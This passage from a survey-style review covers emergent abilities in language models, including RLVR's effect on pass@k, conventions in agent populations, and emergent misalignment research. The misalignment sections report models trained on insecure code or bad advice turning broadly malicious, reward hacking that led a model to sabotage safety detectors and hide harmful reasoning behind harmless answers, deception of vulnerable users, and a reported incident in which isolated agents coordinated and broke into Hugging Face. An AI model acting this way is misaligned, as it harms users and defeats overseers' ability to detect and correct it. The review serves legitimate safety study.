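Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the base and trained models the same mathematics prompts, without solved examples. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark,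 the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of success on one attempt, but the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. This can happen because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being correct, all eight answers sampled per problem here will be wrong 85 per cent of the time. Training then seldom reinforces the correct solution to that problem, and changes made for other problems may make that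 solution even less likely.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found, in experiments with 3,000 prompts and three random seeds, that training was fragile on problems that the base model could solve only through repeated sampling. It proposed protecting the base model's existing behaviour on these problems.

A model whose pass@256 has fallen may still be able to carry out the solutions it no longer reaches. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes starting on a valid solution path from carrying it out. It uses problems whose possible paths can all be listed, and gives the model a minimal opening to test whether it can continue.

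Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. They concluded that a trained model's reasoning is bounded by that of its base model.

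### Lucky answers and other weaknesses

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On the GSM8K word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for 23.

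The paper's printed example shows how hard it is to judge whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible, tries another approach and eventually reaches the correct answer, 73. Its equation is right, but it makes two addition errors of 100 that cancel out. So although the example is good evidence that a base model can backtrack without reinforcement learning, it does little to show that the model's reasoning was sound. The programming results are more convincing, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

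Other parts of the argument have weaker support. To show that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on solutions to only two problems. On the 821 test problems, models trained with three of the six algorithms they tried had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1 per cent. Overall, the results are better evidence that ordinary RLVR makes few new problems solvable than that it always makes some unsolvable.

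Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did better than its base model at every k. Its new abilities came from R1, a much larger model, so this result does not show where R1 got them.

### Problems the base model does not solve

Later work partly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards. Those results came from testing the model before training on one answer per problem, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. When the researchers instead sampled 64 answers per problem from the model before training, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5 per cent of the samples were correct. Much of the benefit of short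 training came from learning the answer format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Longer training may have a larger effect. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, argued that researchers often stop training too early for new abilities to develop. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 sampled answers, while R1-Zero used more than 5 million. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that sustained training improved reasoning itself, though the gain was modest compared with the effect of formatting.

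*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers the most direct reply. It tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. But more problems became unsolvable than solvable, so the average hid the gains.

Some of these gains could be due to chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts. Without any training, it would then have a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in a fresh set of 256. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the base model again on the same problems.

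A second experiment in the paper is less open to this objection. The researchers grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and restricted training updates to one group at a time. Training on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both benchmarks, while training on easier groups could lower it. This suggests the narrowing depends heavily on which problems are used for training.

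*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on sub-tasks a model can already solve lets it build complex solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem requires ten independent steps and the base model gets each right 20 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. Training has only made the model more likely to get each step right, but a few hundred samples from the base model would almost certainly not have included a complete solution.

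The order of problems may matter because a ten-step problem gives a model no useful reward at first, but the model can learn the steps on shorter problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training organised as a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### A result that would decide the matter

The strongest evidence for a new ability would be a set of problems that the base model never solves in a very large number of attempts and that the trained model solves repeatedly in as many attempts. The problems should be absent from the training data and have answers that are nearly impossible to guess, such as programs that must pass thorough tests. The training should include no solutions from a stronger model, and the result should hold across several random seeds.

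No such test can prove that the base model's chance of success was zero, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some small probability. If the base model fails all n attempts, its chance of success is probably below about 3/n, which is 0.03 per cent for 10,000 attempts. If the trained model then succeeded half the time, training would have raised the probability more than 1,600-fold. One could still say that training made an existing ability more likely, but that would no longer help anyone predict what the model can do.

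Researchers should also test the individual steps. If the base model can do each step but almost never solves the whole problem, training has added the ability to combine them. If it cannot do one of the steps at all, training has added a more basic ability. On present evidence, most of the gain from short training on mathematics comes from making solutions the base model can already produce more likely. The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems chosen so that gains are not limited to this effect.

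The distinction matters less to someone who uses the model. A correct answer among 256 is useful only to a person or program that can recognise it. A programmer can use a good set of tests to find the one working program, but a student asking a single question has no such way to find the right answer.

### What the model and the software add to an agent

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might extend models' abilities further if they could interact with an environment over many turns, which would give them experience that pre-training text lacks. Agents interact this way, but it is harder to tell where their abilities come from.

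Suppose an older model completes 10 per cent of a set of tasks on its own and 15 per cent with software that gives it tools and checks its work. A newer model completes 30 per cent on its own and 70 per cent with the same software. Replacing the model adds 20 percentage points without the software and 55 with it, while the software adds 5 points to the older model and 40 to the newer. The gain from each depends on the other, because a model must be good enough to use its tools. These gains can't be calculated from the newer agent's 70 per cent score alone.

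*AgentVerse* (2023), an early attempt at such comparisons, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three arrangements. In the first, a single model answered with a chain of thought. The second added software that recruited expert roles, carried out actions and evaluated the results. In the third, several agents made the decisions together. Testing both models in each arrangement makes it possible to separate the effect of the software from that of the model.

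The paper reported that groups generally did better than single agents and developed collaborative behaviours. The system's designers had created the roles and the procedure for discussion, though they had not programmed every exchange. Groups also make more calls to the model, so a fair test would give a single agent the same amount of computation.

### Shared conventions in groups of agents

Ashery and colleagues used a naming game to study a behaviour that exists only in groups in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). In each round, two agents from a population each choose a name from the same list. They gain if their choices match and lose if they differ. Each agent remembers its own recent rounds but cannot see what the rest of the population is doing, and no central controller tells the agents which name to use.

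According to the revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, populations built from several Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a shared name, with as many as 200 agents and 26 names. Agents that match on a name early become more likely to use it again, which makes further matches more likely, until one name dominates.

The populations often favoured one name over the other. They chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair. They chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of a preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they already favoured A before playing, and the populations settled on it.

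In that last result, an individual preference spread through the population. More surprisingly, a population can favour a name even when its agents show no preference on their own. Suppose new agents choose Q and M equally often, but after a mismatch, those that chose M keep it 60 per cent of the time and those that chose Q keep it 50 per cent of the time. The mismatched agents will then choose M 55 per cent of the time in their next round, and repeated rounds can turn this small lead into a consensus. Testing each agent before its first round would reveal no bias. But the bias in this example comes from how individual agents respond to experience, so a more thorough test of one agent could have predicted it.

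The researchers also added committed agents that always used a name other than the established one. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched to the new name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from about 2 per cent to as much as 67 per cent, a majority, depending on the model.

### Why this fits the older idea of emergence

Emergence in the scale sense is a difference between smaller and larger models. In the naming game, the model stays the same and the convention comes from repeated interactions between its copies. A shared convention requires more than one agent, although a single agent can prefer a name. This is close to Anderson's idea that a large collection of parts can have properties that its individual parts lack.

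The result does not depend on the agents having advanced language skills. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* also simulated 10,000 runs of a minimal naming game with 24 agents that followed simple rules, and the agents agreed sooner when their initial bias was stronger. Krakauer and colleagues give a similar example, a flock of birds, in which local rules produce an orderly pattern without a leader.

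It also suggests a way to apply their test for emergence. The share of agents using each name may be enough to predict which convention will win, without the details of every agent's memory. The size of the committed minority differs greatly between models, so the prediction would also need some information about the model, such as how readily its agents change their choice after a mismatch. If these few quantities predicted the outcome almost as well as a full record of the agents, the convention would have the kind of simple, higher-level description that researchers still lack for most abilities of single models.

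## Benefits, harms and ways to reduce the harms

The taxonomy lists the benefits and harms of emergent abilities in separate rows. The benefits are better generalisation, creative problem-solving and record benchmark scores, with the caveat that models still do badly on some easy tasks. In the 2025 version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti and colleagues support these benefits mainly with gains between successive models. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o scored 13.4 per cent and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 83.3 per cent. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o1 scored 13 per cent and its successor o3 scored 88 per cent. They conclude that planning and self-reflection have become emergent abilities.

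These gains show that the newer models are better, but not that scale is the reason. o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training and in how much computation it does before answering, and OpenAI has not published the size of either. A larger gain since then has the same problem. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. Attributing this gain to emergence in the scale sense would require comparing a series of models that differ only in scale.

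A high score also does not by itself benefit anyone. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. AI developers also now train models directly on mathematics and programming, so these skills may not be emergent even in the implicit sense.

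### Deception and manipulation

For harms, Berti and colleagues use the implicit sense of emergence, so a harm can qualify even if small models show it too.

Their first example is *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, which Thilo Hagendorff posted in 2023 and published in 2024. He found that GPT-4 could mislead other agents in strategic tasks such as bluffing games, and that it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It deceived more often when prompts primed it with Machiavellian traits. He attributed the ability to better reasoning, since earlier models such as GPT-2 lacked it.

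The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out how to deceive someone, but weaker evidence that it tended to do so unprompted. Later studies of emergent misalignment looked at that tendency, and some found that models deceived without being asked to.

Williams and colleagues (2024) studied how training can reward manipulation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models to give answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate misleading answers highly. In controlled conversations, the trained models deceived vulnerable users and encouraged harmful behaviour while treating other users normally. Standard tests for toxic language and flattery did not detect this. If one user in fifty is vulnerable and a model manipulates only those users, a tester who reads 100 random conversations will find about two cases, and a tester who simulates only ordinary users will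 find none.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, in an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

### Broad misalignment from insecure code

In these cases the harmful behaviour is close to what training rewarded or the prompt invited. Emergent misalignment is more surprising because the harm spreads to unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions.

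The researchers asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and again for coherence. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for agreement with human values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The questions were chosen to bring out the behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

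Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so Betley and colleagues suggest that a model generalises from the apparent intent behind the code.

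The effect also depends on the form of the question. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, misalignment rose in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A developer who tests such a model with ordinary questions would underestimate the problem or miss it.

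Betley and colleagues claim this behaviour is emergent in the scale sense. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, they report more of it in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. They also point out that nobody had predicted it.

The evidence on emergent misalignment fits the implicit sense of "emergent" better. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so small models can show it too. It generally grew with model size, though not in the Gemma family. Nobody predicted it because nobody had looked for it, not because tests showed a flat curve in small models and then a jump in large ones.

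### One direction inside the model

To study a simpler case, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99 per cent of answers were coherent. They also showed that a very small change to the network was enough to cause this misalignment.

The change was a rank-1 LoRA adapter. If a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapter changes the output to

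Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The term a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, b, to the output. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues looked for a similar direction in the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used nine rank-1 adapters to make the model misaligned, then calculated the direction by subtracting its average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. When they added this direction to the original model's activations, up to 50 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Removing it from the misaligned model restored normal behaviour.

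The direction also worked in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. According to the revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, directions from different training runs had cosine similarities above 0.8, meaning the angles between them were less than 37 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually at nearly 90 degrees to each other. This is strong evidence that different bad datasets change the same model in a similar way.

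The shared direction accounts for only part of the effect. Six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two specialised in the subject of the training data. Steering only those two produced bad medical advice without the general misalignment.

### Personas learned in pre-training

Finding a direction that produces misalignment does not explain why training on insecure code would strengthen that direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones.

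Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They used 44 test questions to compare GPT-4o before and after it trained on bad answers, and selected 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment.

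The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

A simplified calculation shows how a persona could explain the results on insecure code. Suppose a model treats its answers as coming from either a helpful character, who writes insecure code 10 per cent of the time, or a malicious one, who writes it 90 per cent of the time. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of the helpful character. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by nine, so after four answers the odds are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the malicious character.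 If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would write it equally often, so the odds don't change. Real training changes parameters gradually and need not involve two distinct characters, but the calculation matches the result of the control experiment, in which users requested insecure code.

Wang and colleagues found other evidence for this account. Training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced broad misalignment, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward, being a single number, contains much less information than a written answer, so the misalignment probably came from something the model already represented. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some reasoning models' chains of thought.

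The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had chosen the feature partly by comparing the same models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provided a better test in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They looked for similar features in four open-weight models and found that strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports a link to human writing, though only retraining a model without such stories would show that they are the cause.

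One persona can't account for all the differences between misaligned models. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. For the mechanism test in the revised survey, researchers have therefore shown causal control, but not that one feature is enough to predict what the model will do.

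Some of the variation may be predictable before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Reward hacking and contaminated data

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad datasets. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a pre-trained model, gave it information about three ways to cheat on programming tests, and trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time misalignment rose on all six of their other tests.

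In one of these tests, the model worked as a coding agent on the researchers' own safety project. It sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts, and the detectors it wrote in those cases were only 65 per cent as effective. In 40 to 80 per cent of misaligned responses, the harmful reasoning came before a harmless final answer. If 10 per cent of all responses were misaligned, someone who read only the final answers would see misalignment in 2 to 6 per cent.

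Cheating in training can lead to wider harm, but how much seems to depend on the training environment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it showed no misalignment on their main test, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up Anthropic's study at the UK AI Security Institute. A reader commenting on the post noted that misalignment was low on all but one of the tests.

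Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on contaminated data, and measured honesty by comparing each model's apparent beliefs with its statements under pressure. According to the revised survey, adding 1 per cent of misaligned examples to ordinary training data reduced honesty by more than 20 per cent. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two other ability tests did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the drop in honesty.

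In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on its own conversations with simulated users. The model became more deceptive when 10 per cent of those users were biased, so deliberately bad examples were not needed for this effect. This result extends Williams and colleagues' earlier concern about learning from users.

### Whether misalignment appears suddenly

According to the revised survey, three of the six main studies found an abrupt phase transition, while those by Soligo, Wang and Hu did not examine the question. The three positive results concern different measurements and do not establish a general pattern.

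Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ after about 40 steps, and the probability of misaligned answers then rose steadily in the insecure group. They found that this change behaved differently from grokking, although the survey's table lists it as "grokking-like". Removing the penalty on large parameters, which should make grokking less likely, had no effect. Training for more than one pass through the data produced a plateau instead of a late improvement. They still call the change a kind of phase transition, though the probabilities they measured showed little sign of a jump.

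Turner and colleagues found a sudden internal change, in which the direction of the adapter rotated within a few training steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the rate of cheating stayed near zero for about 50 steps and then rose sharply, possibly because reinforcement learning cannot reward a cheat until the model has tried it. Once a cheat succeeds by chance, the algorithm makes it more likely, which leads to further successes. The sharp rise may therefore be due more to the model finding a working cheat than to a sudden reorganisation inside it.

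### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents behaved harmfully outside a planned study of misalignment. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

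The coordination is emergent in the implicit sense if nobody trained the agents to organise this way. It is not evidence of emergence with scale, because the incident includes no comparison with smaller models. It also differs from the misalignment that Betley and colleagues describe, which has no particular goal. METR found that the agents' behaviour seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored them, not at stealing the answers. Reward hacking is therefore a closer comparison than a malicious persona, although a single incident cannot establish what kind of training produced the behaviour.

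### What the remedies change

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by screening the training data, retraining the model on good examples, suppressing an internal feature, or changing how the training prompt describes the bad behaviour.

| Remedy | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | Wang and colleagues | Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health advice or 75% of code was bad |
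| Retraining on good examples | Wang and colleagues | About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%; correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% |
| Suppressing a direction | Soligo and colleagues | 78–90% less misalignment in models trained on other data |
| Reframing the prompt | MacDiarmid and colleagues | 75–90% less misalignment |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models and definitions of misalignment. A reduction of 78 to 90 per cent also leaves a substantial problem if the original rate is high. If 40 per cent of answers were misaligned at first, between 4 and 9 per cent would still be misaligned afterwards.

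Screening removes the cause before training, but someone has to check the data, and no single level of contamination is safe in every case. Wang and colleagues' models gave malicious answers only when a fairly large share of the examples was bad, while Hu and colleagues, who measured a different harm, found that models became less honest with 1 per cent bad data. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature became more active at 5 per cent bad data, when their test still showed no misalignment. Monitoring that feature could therefore give an early warning, at least for a kind of misalignment that researchers already know.

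Some harmful training data looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers to train another model. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make the second model misaligned. A developer would therefore need to know which model produced the data as well as what the data contains.

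Retraining required the fewest resources of the remedies in these experiments, taking only 35 steps with four examples each. However, it did not undo everything the model had learned. After retraining on health advice, the model was more likely to write insecure code than after retraining on secure code. Some misaligned behaviours remained above their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result does not show that light retraining can fix every kind of misalignment.

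The reward hacking experiments support that warning. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model ordinary chat-based RLHF safety training, which did not cover agentic tasks, it behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

Suppressing an internal direction requires no new training examples, but it requires access to the model's activations and can damage the model's answers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of their interventions so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, which would still be too many for most products. Vetter and colleagues changed individual features in misaligned open-weight models and brought their rates of misalignment close to the original levels. Other researchers have suppressed such directions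 during fine-tuning, which Betley and colleagues say can substantially reduce misalignment. Each of these methods starts from a direction that researchers found by studying known bad behaviour, so they provide little evidence about harms nobody has yet identified.

The least intuitive remedy is to reframe the prompt, which MacDiarmid and colleagues call inoculation prompting. During reinforcement learning, they added a line to the prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the cheating led to less harmful behaviour in other settings. As in the control experiment where users asked for insecure code, the model learned the narrow behaviour in a setting where it did not imply bad intent.

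The developer still has a model that cheats, so this method cannot replace fixing the tests. It is also unclear how widely the method works. The reader who commented on Golechha and colleagues' study pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. The error bars were wide and most rates were low, so this is more a reason to repeat the experiment than a refutation.

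Stopping training early is less promising. Betley and colleagues found that the model was still improving at the narrow task after misalignment had begun to rise, so a developer who stopped in time to avoid misalignment would end up with a model less skilled at the task. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned.

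The experiments behind all four remedies tested models one at a time. Ashery and colleagues used a naming game to show that a group can develop a bias that its members do not show before they interact. According to the revised survey, they concluded that researchers must evaluate alignment at the group level, because individually safe models can form an unsafe population. A remedy that makes one agent give good answers could still fail when hundreds of agents exchange messages, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

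## Whether emergent abilities can be predicted and tested for

Forecasting a score is much easier once small models have begun to improve at the task. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's task scores from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, though it did not publish the full method and said that some abilities remained hard to predict. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes the harder problem of predicting when a larger model will beat chance while every existing model still performs at chance.

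### Counting rare successes

To measure the very low success rates that small tests miss, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling until the model succeeds:

1. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it immediately.
2. Sampling continues until r answers have passed, where r is 1 or 2, or until it reaches a limit of 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the task.
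3. If this took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.
4. The researchers fit a curve to the success rates of small models and extend it to a larger one.

The curve is

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This is the formula behind the metric argument, with the length of the answer absorbed into c. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

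ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

One of the harder problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how the method works. Hu and colleagues' three smallest models never solved it. The next three had these success rates:

| Parameters (billions) | Success rate | ln N | ln(−ln(success rate)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.0625% | −0.70 | 2.00 |
| 0.892 | 0.1875% | −0.11 | 1.84 |
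| 1.542 | 0.8125% | 0.43 | 1.57 |

The best straight line through these points has α = 0.38 and c = 5.8. For a model with 2.45 billion parameters, N^(−α) is 0.71, so the forecast is exp(−5.8 × 0.71), or about 1.6 per cent.

The same line predicts a 50 per cent success rate at about 275 billion parameters. A line through only the two larger models predicts it at 83 billion, and a line through only the two smaller ones at 2,500 billion. For the 2.45-billion-parameter model, those two lines predict success rates of 2.1 and 0.9 per cent. The forecast for the next model is therefore fairly stable, but the predicted size needed for a 50 per cent success rate varies thirtyfold. The lowest rate in the table corresponds to one success in 1,600 attempts, so luck alone could change the result considerably.

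Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question, and where successes were too rare, they also used the loss on the correct answer. On HumanEval, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent for the first series, and the actual rate was 5.990, which gives the paper's headline error of 0.05 per cent. The errors in the other three tests were 1.7, 2.9 and 19 per cent. The largest was on Emoji Movie, which involves naming a film from a description in emoji and is the only one of the three tasks that they single out as a standard example of emergence.

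These results show that success rates too low for an ordinary test to measure can follow a predictable curve, but not that the method can forecast a jump. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest model, and its success rates were still between 0.26 and 6 per cent.

Some abilities also grow faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues found this on five of eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. They prove that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration if the success rate on each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits progress. They suggest that a model contains several circuits for the same task, and that larger models eventually rely on one that improves faster with size. A curve based on two circuits fits the data better, but it also has more adjustable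 constants, so the better fit is weak evidence for their explanation. If they are right, a forecast based on small models could describe a circuit that larger models no longer rely on.

PassUntil also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would hide any small improvement.

### From compute to loss to score

A second method forecasts the loss first and then the score. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a power law relating compute to loss, using only the finished models. To relate loss to scores, they also used checkpoints saved during training, which gave them many more data points. They fitted a straight line to the checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance.

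They then forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which used about 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. Across six benchmarks, the forecasts were within 5 per cent of the actual scores for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. These percentages are relative to the actual score, so an error of 10 per cent on a score of 60 is 6 points.

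The method discards checkpoints near chance, so it forecasts how an ability will grow after it appears. A developer whose models all perform at chance would have no data for the second stage.

The method also needs changes when the training data changes. Chen and colleagues found that average loss predicted scores poorly when they varied the mixture of code and general text. A model can get worse at predicting code and better at predicting other text while its average loss stays the same. They therefore measured loss separately for each kind of text and used a small neural network to predict the score from these losses. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) similarly found that the relation between training loss and test loss depends mainly on the choice of pre-training data. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports that such relations held at 20 times the compute used to fit them, but it forecast loss, which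 is easier to predict than accuracy.

Meta used a two-stage forecast over a much larger range for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute, starting from models trained with at most 10²² operations, and only slightly underestimated the flagship model's final performance. Meta also used older models with more training to relate loss to accuracy, so it did not have to infer the accuracy at low loss from the small models alone.

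Researchers disagree about whether predicting loss first helps. Chen and colleagues found that it gave much better forecasts than predicting the score directly from compute. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that these two-stage methods often fitted the small models better but forecast the larger ones worse, because the second stage magnified errors in the predicted loss.

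The two studies used different direct formulas. Chen and colleagues used a power law with no upper limit, which would eventually predict scores above 100 per cent and was therefore a weak baseline. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* tested a two-parameter law on models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that it described accuracy well when the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed. Direct forecasting therefore seems reasonable for a developer who keeps the training recipe constant. Loss is more useful for comparing models that used the same amount of compute in different ways.

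### Fine-tuning small models to bring the threshold forward

Snell and colleagues' method can predict when an ability will emerge from models that still perform at chance on an ordinary few-shot test. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pre-training loss, and so in a weaker model. More fine-tuning examples raise that loss further. They therefore fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

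They describe the threshold by

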